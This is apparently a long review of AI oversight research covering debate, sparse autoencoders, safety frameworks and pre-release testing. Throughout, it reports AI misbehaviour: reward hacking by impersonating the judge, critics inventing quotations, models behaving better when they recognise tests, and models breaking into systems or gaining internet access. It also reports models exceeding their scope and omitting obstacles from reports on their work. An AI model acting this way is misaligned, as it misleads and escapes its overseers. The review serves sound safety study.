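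*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests one reason why results without hidden information vary so much. It found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Arguing well does not make up for lacking that advantage. Developers who want to use debate therefore need to know that the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors in the task concerned, not just that it scores higher on general tests.

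### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting example, Bob always knew which half of Alice's count was wrong. A dishonest debater might instead build an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and their standard example also involves primes.

Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime. Bob knows from a quick mathematical test that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal a divisor. Alice argues that the number has no divisor in any of 100 ranges, which together cover every possibility. One of these 100 claims is false, but identifying it would require finding a divisor, which could take longer than the age of the universe. If Bob has to pick one claim to dispute, he will probably pick a true one and lose. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which real models lack.

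*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules so that Bob estimates the probability that each of Alice's claims is true, instead of having to find the flaw. In this example, he could give each of the 100 claims a 99% probability, which implies that about one is false and undermines her conclusion. To win, Alice must pick a claim and show that his estimate for it is wrong. If she can't tell where the divisor is either, she can't improve on his estimates.

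But Bob could also give each of 100 true claims a 99% probability, which would make a correct conclusion look doubtful. The proof therefore assumes that the honest side has a stable argument, one whose conclusion still holds if the estimates are slightly wrong. A conclusion with several independent lines of support may meet this condition, but one that depends on every step in a long chain of reasoning may not. In theory, the new rules remove one objection to debate, but nobody can say in advance how many important questions have stable arguments.

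### Training models through debate

Most of these experiments asked existing models to debate, whereas the original proposal was to train models through debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became more accurate as training made the debaters stronger. In one test, each debater made a single statement, so the format was identical to hearing from two separate advisers. Judges were still more accurate with the models trained to debate, which suggests that competition during training had changed how the models argued.

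*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test, also at Google DeepMind. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model replaces the human evaluators. Reward hacking means exploiting the evaluator's errors to score well without doing the task. In the test, a model solved mathematics problems, a critic trained from the same model argued that each solution was wrong, and a weaker model acted as judge. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The baseline used the same judge without a critic.

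Without a critic, the judge became worse at recognising correct answers as training went on, and the solver's accuracy eventually fell while its reward kept rising. The solver learned to insert comments in which it pretended to be the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy did not collapse. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The two-point gain is small, but the stability could be more useful, because outside mathematics developers often have no answer key they can use to tell when training has started to do harm.

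The critic could also exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting criticisms to 50 to 150 words. They think that without such restrictions, models trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge by default. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution it was criticising. Letting the solver reply made up for some of the judge's weakness.

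In another experiment, the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the correct verdict. This is evidence against a simple version of the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because identifying the correct verdict was not enough to win. The DeepMind team also discusses a similar study by Wells and colleagues, in which solvers became more accurate but critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The team attributes some of the difference to the easier mathematics problems in that study, on which the model already did well before training.

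### Judges with mistaken beliefs

Debate is supposed to help people even when they start out wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this without hiding a text from the judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten scientific and technological subjects, and 507 people took part across five experiments. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the general subject. Individual judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

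The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because there were only two possible answers and the judges began below the 50% that guessing would achieve. If the debate had merely confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points. If there were 92 judges in the group, which would fit the reported percentages, the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68% and includes guessing. Groups that used weighted voting did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy on those, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

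Results with model judges were mixed. In the tests without an induced belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. A developer who uses a model as the judge in training therefore cannot assume that debate will help that judge without testing it.

An adversarial format may not be the best way to use two models. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had models work through their disagreements together. This beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge but did slightly worse than debate with two stronger judges. The comparison used only one pair of advising models, so it justifies including collaboration as a baseline but not yet preferring it.

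### Who uses debate, and safety cases built on it

Companies, universities and governments have supported research on debate. Google DeepMind ran both the 2024 comparison and the 2026 training experiment, and Anthropic researchers co-wrote the Michael and Khan studies. Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Samsung Research, Apple and the US National Science Foundation funded the first Parrish study. None of these studies reports that a company has used debate to train a released product, but companies do not publish everything about their training, so unreported use is possible.

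The most ambitious plan is to use debate in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The argument has four main claims: training has made the system good at debate, being good at debate means it is mostly honest, it will stay honest once in use, and its work can tolerate occasional errors. The sketch became the basis for the alignment section of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda.

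The experiments so far mainly address the second claim, and only for questions with known answers. They do not test whether a model that is honest in debates stays honest when it works alone for weeks. The sketch concludes that the argument is "not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better techniques before relying on it. The UK institute is therefore researching debate rather than using it as a safeguard.

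*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to identify hazards and reduce them. Many AI safety cases instead justify a finished system at deployment. A developer following the older practice would start with the ways sabotage could cause harm and ask what debate does to help prevent each one.

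### What would count against debate

Irving and colleagues named some signs of failure in advance. Debate is not working if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end, which researchers can measure by asking for the judge's opinion along the way. They considered it acceptable for debates on hard questions to end in admitted ignorance, but warned that successful lies could be disastrous. They did not say how often either failure would have to occur before researchers should abandon debate.

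Researchers have usually attributed disappointing results to features of the experiment. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need more than one turn, Michael and colleagues pointed to GPT-4's weakness as a debater, and the 2024 DeepMind team pointed to the lack of training. People can defend any theory by revising the assumptions around it, so it matters whether they test each explanation. Debate researchers often did. Adding a second turn did not help, but stronger debaters helped in Khan and colleagues' experiment, and training helped in DeepMind's 2026 experiment.

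Evidence against debate would be harder to explain away if judges became less accurate as debaters became more skilled. Khan and colleagues and the 2024 DeepMind team both treat the opposite trend as evidence that debate can keep working as models get stronger, so by the same reasoning a consistent decline should count against it. The most informative test would use trained debaters and human judges who can read everything the debaters can. It would also need dishonest debaters who try hard to win, since Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their honest debaters may have won partly because the dishonest ones missed better strategies. The closest result so far comes from DeepMind's preliminary runs, in which a critic overwhelmed its judge, although that judge was a small model and a word limit was enough to restore the balance.

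## Sparse autoencoders for reading a model's internals

Debate and preference training judge a model by its answers, while interpretability researchers study the numbers it computes to produce them, hoping to find dangerous knowledge or intentions that the answers do not reveal. From late 2023, many relied on sparse autoencoders, small neural networks trained to split those numbers into separate concepts. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a much simpler method beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. Their team, which had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, cut back that work.

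### More concepts than neurons

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called activations. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Few neurons stand for a single concept, so researchers can't read a model just by watching its neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

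*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) investigated a possible explanation, called superposition. According to this theory, a model represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any neuron. A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. The model can therefore represent more features than it has neurons. However, the features interfere with one another, because activating one looks like slightly activating others. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features are then rarely active together.

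Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in tiny networks trained on artificial data. One network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbour. The network can filter out weak false signals like these. The experiment proved that superposition can happen, but the researchers said it was very unclear how far their results would apply to real networks.

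### How an autoencoder separates the features

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It takes a list of activations x and computes a strength f for each of m features, where m is usually much larger than the number of activations and no strength can be negative. It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions d, each of length 1 and multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

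Here b is a constant offset. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule for computing the strengths, to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real and rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. Some later designs limit the number of active features directly.

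The pentagon shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose one feature is active with strength 1. An autoencoder could rebuild the activations with zero error either from that feature alone or from its two neighbours with strength 1.62 each. The penalty is λ for the correct answer and 3.24λ for the wrong one.

The penalty can also lead the autoencoder to wrongly blend two concepts into one feature. If two features at right angles often occur together with strength 1, representing them separately incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single direction halfway between them would rebuild the same activations with a penalty of 1.41λ.

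Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of activations from a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They concentrated on one autoencoder with 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the text but 81% of the places where the feature was active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, so the feature affected the model's output and was not merely a pattern in the data. No single neuron was equivalent to the feature. The researchers studied this feature and a few others in detail because these were easy to analyse, but they also argued that the typical feature was interpretable.

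### The hope of listing every feature

Behavioural tests reveal only the problems they provoke. A complete list of a model's features would let researchers look for dangerous concepts that nobody had thought to test for, and then monitor or suppress them. Researchers have called this plan enumerative safety. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the plan's assumptions and traces the plan partly to Elhage and colleagues' paper.

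The plan works only if the list of features is complete, since a missing feature could be the dangerous one. The listed features must also be the ones the model uses, and people must be able to tell what each one means. Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee any of this. In the pentagon example, the wrong pair of features rebuilt the activations perfectly. An autoencoder can also miss a feature that appears in one input in a million and still score well, because the omission adds almost nothing to the average error.

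Reconstruction error was therefore a proxy. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single number to measure whether an autoencoder was working and found nothing satisfactory, so they used a combination of reconstruction error, statistics on how often features were active, tests on toy models and their own inspection of the features.

### DeepMind's test on harmful prompts

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make some practical task easier. They tested this on detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Their baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. They compared it with probes that used only one or a few of an autoencoder's features.

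The researchers expected the linear probe to do better on familiar prompts because it was trained directly for the task. They thought the autoencoder might do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

The probes learned from 4,046 examples of harmful and harmless requests, some reworded to make harmful requests look innocent or the reverse. Another 3,850 examples came from a different distribution, with different sources and kinds of rewording. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

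The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The autoencoders had not been trained on real chatbot conversations, so the team fine-tuned them on some, which closed only about half of the gap.

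The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. On familiar test prompts, this probe scored 0.002 below the one trained on the original activations, but on unfamiliar prompts the gap was 0.048. The autoencoder had therefore discarded information that mattered for the task, and the loss was obvious only on unfamiliar prompts.

Because the baseline's score was nearly perfect, the experiment could show that the autoencoders were worse or about as good, but not that they were better. The team had said in advance that nearly matching the baseline by a different method would count in the autoencoders' favour. It described the gap that remained with five or more features as generally small, so the result was disappointing but not a complete failure.

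The autoencoders did help the team find flaws in the data. One feature separated harmful from harmless prompts by responding to question marks, because only the harmless examples included questions. The team corrected this and similar flaws before the final comparison. The correction probably helped the linear probe too, which might otherwise have learned to detect question marks.

### A wider comparison with stronger baselines

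The DeepMind test used one task, which could have been an unlucky choice. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on 113 datasets, with subjects ranging from grammar to newspaper headlines. Two of its five authors also worked on the DeepMind test, so the two studies are not fully independent.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary methods would improve results. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding the probes slightly lowered average performance. They also tried scarce data, unbalanced data, wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs, where they expected meaningful concepts to be most useful, but autoencoders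 gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions.

A feature can fail even when its description is convincing. In one example, a feature that seemed to detect mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations, because it responded to the English phrase and not to the idea. A safety monitor built on such a feature could miss a dangerous request in another language.

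The paper also explains how an earlier study at Anthropic could have found a slight advantage for autoencoders. When Kantamneni and colleagues let autoencoder probes use a whole prompt while the baseline used only its last token (a word or part of a word), the autoencoder probes beat the baseline on 19.6% of datasets. When the baseline could use the whole prompt too, that fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins came from restricting the baseline to the last token.

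### Did the test address the central claim?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to the conclusion DeepMind drew from its test. He argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar prompts. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and that could be false even if autoencoders worked well. Marks still considered the negative results valuable, but thought they showed the limits of interpretability more generally.

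Smith and colleagues partly agreed, writing that they had become unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on this task. Harmful intent might depend on more concepts than a short list can capture, or on the judgement of whoever labelled the data. Another reader in the same comment thread as Marks suggested predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it would refuse a request, because the model might represent harm differently from the way the dataset defines it.

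A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that if the case for autoencoders is practical, they should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. This is a good reason not to use them for that purpose, but it doesn't answer Marks's point about the central claim. Testing that claim requires an experiment where researchers know the true features.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of autoencoder on artificial activations, each made by combining about 20 of 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. In the more realistic version of the test, some features were much rarer than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variation in these activations, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Those three included JumpReLU, the type DeepMind had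 used for its test, and Matryoshka, a newer design that Smith and colleagues had called an optimistic sign.

The autoencoders recovered almost exclusively common features. This is a problem for enumerative safety, because a concept that matters for a rare catastrophe may seldom appear in ordinary text. However, when all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the similar BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200. The features could therefore be found, and some of the failure came from the design of particular autoencoders.

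Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models, whose true features nobody knows. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they fixed one part at random values or let it move only slightly from a random start. The restricted versions came close on the usual measures:

| Measure | Restricted autoencoders | Ordinary autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
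| How well descriptions of features predict their activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Precise editing of the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The comparison shows that a good score on these measures does not prove that the features are the model's own. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point, that a network does not necessarily use a feature just because people can describe it well. One of the restricted versions could still turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, which leaves it considerable room to learn, so the comparison does not show that ordinary autoencoders find only noise.

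These experiments test the central claim more directly than the probes did. Marks was right that poor probe results do not prove that the decomposition is poor, but the autoencoders also did badly when researchers could check the decomposition itself.

### Judging interpretability by tasks

Besides the harmful-prompt test, DeepMind's team considered other groups' disappointing results from using autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. Most successes with a clear baseline involved narrow or artificial tasks. Smith and colleagues argued that no single failure was strong evidence, but that a real breakthrough should have been easier to demonstrate. They speculated that the field had invested too much in autoencoders.

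In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* generalised this lesson. It announced that the team had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. The team would instead choose a goal that matters for safety and measure progress with a "proxy task", an objective task on current models that stands in for the goal. The team also advised researchers to try simple methods first and develop complicated ones only when those fail.

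The team used its own work on autoencoders as a cautionary example. It spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Lower error counted as progress, but the researchers could not say how low it needed to be or what an autoencoder with that error could do. They felt they had learned little in the first six months about whether autoencoders could make activations interpretable, and far more once they tried tasks such as probing.

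DeepMind's team took its example of success from Anthropic. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in certain tests, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers found a direction associated with this recognition by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted that direction from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple method, although DeepMind's team would have predicted in 2024 that they would make such steering easier.

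Proxy tasks can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie. It could score perfectly on a test full of admissions but miss any lie that a model planned more carefully. The Claude experiment has a similar weakness, because the subtracted direction might have been connected with misalignment as well as with testing. Removing it could then have caused some of the bad behaviour. DeepMind's team doubts that this happened but thinks it is important to check.

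The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways a task could diverge from the goal, and to replace the task when it does. This depends on researchers noticing the divergence, and they have no general test for it. But reconstruction error has the same problem, and it is further from practical use than a task such as detecting harmful prompts, where a failure is at least a failure at something people want done.

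Another objection is that researchers will stop attempting open-ended work. One commenter on DeepMind's post argued that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned around the uses of their theories. The team conceded that this might be true and said its members disagreed about how much open-ended work to do. It still thought that most interpretability researchers already favoured such work, so an additional researcher would do more good on measurable tasks. The team also said it was hard to tell how many people were really attempting complete reverse-engineering.

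### What autoencoders are still good for

Autoencoders do not need labelled examples, so they can find patterns nobody was looking for. A linear probe can detect harmful intent only after someone has collected examples of it. DeepMind's team therefore kept autoencoders as a tool for exploration. Autoencoders had helped researchers discover, for instance, that a model represents whether it knows facts about a particular person or thing.

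Simpler methods have matched some of these successes. In one exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and challenged colleagues to find it. Autoencoders helped, but the colleagues could also search the training data, which included obviously suspicious documents. Marks and others used autoencoder features to remove a gender bias from a classifier without data labelled by gender, but deleting gendered words later worked well on the same task. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could also reveal flaws in datasets, though autoencoders made it easier to identify several separate flaws.

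Research on the method continued after DeepMind's decision. The company announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its public collection of autoencoders, the same month it turned to measurable tasks. Shi and colleagues' survey of September 2026 covers autoencoders and other ways of finding features, including their use for monitoring concepts, steering and editing models, and working out what fine-tuning has changed. It concludes that the features found are useful in particular settings, which is a much weaker claim than saying the features form a complete list.

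### Why the team changed course quickly

DeepMind's team cut back its work on autoencoders about 17 months after Bricken and colleagues' paper, whereas many practices in medicine and law continue for far longer after evidence turns against them. The team could get an answer quickly because its test needed only a few thousand labelled prompts, not years of following patients to see whether they survived. The team had also predicted where autoencoders should do best, which made the failure harder to explain away.

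Linear probes were already available, needed little compute, and worked almost perfectly on the task, so the team could drop autoencoders and still have a working method. No law required autoencoders, and users did not rely on them as a safeguard. The researchers who ran the test also decided how to spend their own time, so they could act on the result without persuading a regulator or a customer.

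The team also earned some credit for publishing the failure, since the forum where they posted it promoted the post, partly because they had reported negative results and changed their plans in response. A company that had advertised autoencoders as a safeguard would have had more to lose by publishing such results.

The decision was also easier because it was partial and reversible. The team warned that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that better training could fix, and said it might return if someone made progress on the main problems. TopK succeeded when features were equally common, which is a reason to keep some research going. Researchers could now try a new design on the harmful-prompt test and on Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic features before working on it for another year.

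## Pre-release tests and company safety frameworks

Companies rely on pre-release tests, unlike sparse autoencoders, to decide whether a model is safe enough to launch. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for making that decision. It lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for, the level at which each one requires more safeguards, and the safeguards the company will add at that level.

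### The argument for thresholds

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. The frameworks center on if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help someone with modest training build a biological weapon, the company must have strong protections against misuse and theft of the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready.

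If-then commitments let a company postpone expensive safeguards until a model needs them. They also commit the company to those safeguards before it has a valuable product waiting for release. Anthropic (2026) hoped that its policy would push its staff to build safeguards faster, that competitors would copy it, and that test results would persuade governments to act.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and a model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards even during development. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's rules then require it to stop further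 development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

Safety frameworks reduce harm only if the tests find the danger, the company changes what it does in response, and that change prevents harm. In 2025 and 2026, companies reported that tests had found dangerous abilities and that they had changed decisions as a result. Nobody has yet shown that those decisions made harm less common.

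### What a clean result can show

Many safety tests send a model a fixed set of harmful requests and count how often it complies. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper of July 2026, Bandana Kaur calculates how much a test without failures can establish. Suppose each of n independent prompts has probability p of producing a harmful answer. The probability that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

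(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, the upper bound is about 0.6%, or one harmful answer in 174. A model that complied at that rate would give about 5,700 harmful answers per million similar requests.

The table shows how often a model would pass without a single failure, using Kaur's figures.

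| True rate of harmful answers | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

Tests of ordinary size work well for common failures, and Kaur argues against critics who dismiss benchmarks as nearly worthless. If a model fails once in 100 requests, a test of 299 prompts has about a 5% chance of missing the problem. If it fails once in 100,000, the test needs almost 300,000 prompts to be as reliable. A 520-prompt test also barely separates a model that fails once in 1,000 requests from one that fails half as often, because the first passes 59% of the time and the second 77%. Nobody knows how often a model would give real help with a mass-casualty weapon, but if the rate is very low, adding more prompts is not a practical way to rule out such help.

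The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, but benchmark designers often write many variations on a few templates. If each template produced 25 prompts and the answers within a template had a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts would carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound would be roughly 2%.

A clean result also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This difference matters less than it seems, because the queries came from ordinary use, and attackers' requests may look more like the benchmark prompts. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question.

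Skilled testers can learn much more from a single attempt. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would then be as reassuring as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. To estimate the 90%, testers must run the campaign on a model they know has the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, companies routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

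### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, passing the test does not show that it will behave as well with users.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model would give harmful answers to 2% of certain requests in real use, but recognises 90% of test prompts and always refuses those. Testers would see a failure rate of 0.2%. The model would have about a 35% chance of passing a 520-prompt test with no harmful answers, compared with about 0.003% if it could not recognise tests. If it passed, testers would calculate an upper bound of 0.6% on its failure rate in real use, but allowing for the prompts it recognised would raise that bound to almost 6%. In practice, testers do not know what share of test prompts a model recognises. If it recognised all of them, testers would not find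 the problem however many prompts they used.

Testers can try their tests on a model known to be dangerous, but that model may not hide its behaviour. Testers who succeed with it may therefore overestimate their chances with a model that hides its behaviour.

In the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described in the section on sparse autoencoders, the model misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed a direction associated with recognising tests. This suggests that recognising a test can make a model behave better. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The two models did about equally well on most alignment tests. If the newer model recognises tests more often, an equal score is weaker evidence that it behaves well outside them.

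Mowshowitz concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, future Astra models will always know when they are being tested. That goes further than the evidence, since a model could show more signs of awareness just because it mentions being tested more often. But developers share the basic concern. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can keep showing that its models are safe with respect to sabotage, because they may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

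### Clear and ambiguous findings

Evaluation awareness is much less of a problem when a test finds a dangerous ability. A model that recognises a test and still breaks into a well-protected system has shown that it can do so. A model that fails may lack the ability, be hiding it, or have needed better tools.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The model also scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from more recently disclosed ones, and Astra again far outperformed its predecessor. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level.

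This is good evidence that tests can find a danger, but not that they usually do. Estimating how often tests miss a dangerous ability would require knowing which of the models that passed had it, and outsiders don't know this.

Tests of biological risk have given less certain results. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biological tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

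Anthropic has also struggled to define some thresholds. It revised the one for automating AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and acknowledged that it had been hard to make measurable. A company can more easily interpret an ambiguous threshold in its own interest. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself worried that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could require expensive safeguards or even a pause.

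### Anthropic's pledge and OpenAI's pauses

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the company's framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed that language in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

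The old pledge was weaker than many people believed. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new policy posted on the day of its release, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would ever pause. They think it is better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

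Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay, both for models that could largely automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, until it can match them. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

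No test result had required Anthropic to stop when it changed the policy, because its models had not yet reached the higher levels. But the change shows that a company can remove a restriction on itself before the restriction takes effect. The framework's safeguard requirements had more effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, including classifiers that block dangerous content. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop these protections.

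OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the clearest case of a test finding changing a decision. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical abilities, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development, as its framework required.

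OpenAI made other pauses in 2026, but they are weaker evidence that thresholds work. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its latest models' training. It gave several reasons, including Astra's abilities and a July incident in which its models had broken into another company's systems. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September after a model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI made that pause because containment had failed, not because of a score on a test of dangerous abilities.

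OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September for reasons that had little to do with a capability threshold. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). These are safety concerns, but OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to act on them, since customers dislike a product that exceeds its instructions or misreports its work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. In the company's own tests, the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Outsiders don't have the same figure for GPT-6.1, so they cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 improved on the fault that had helped to stop the earlier release.

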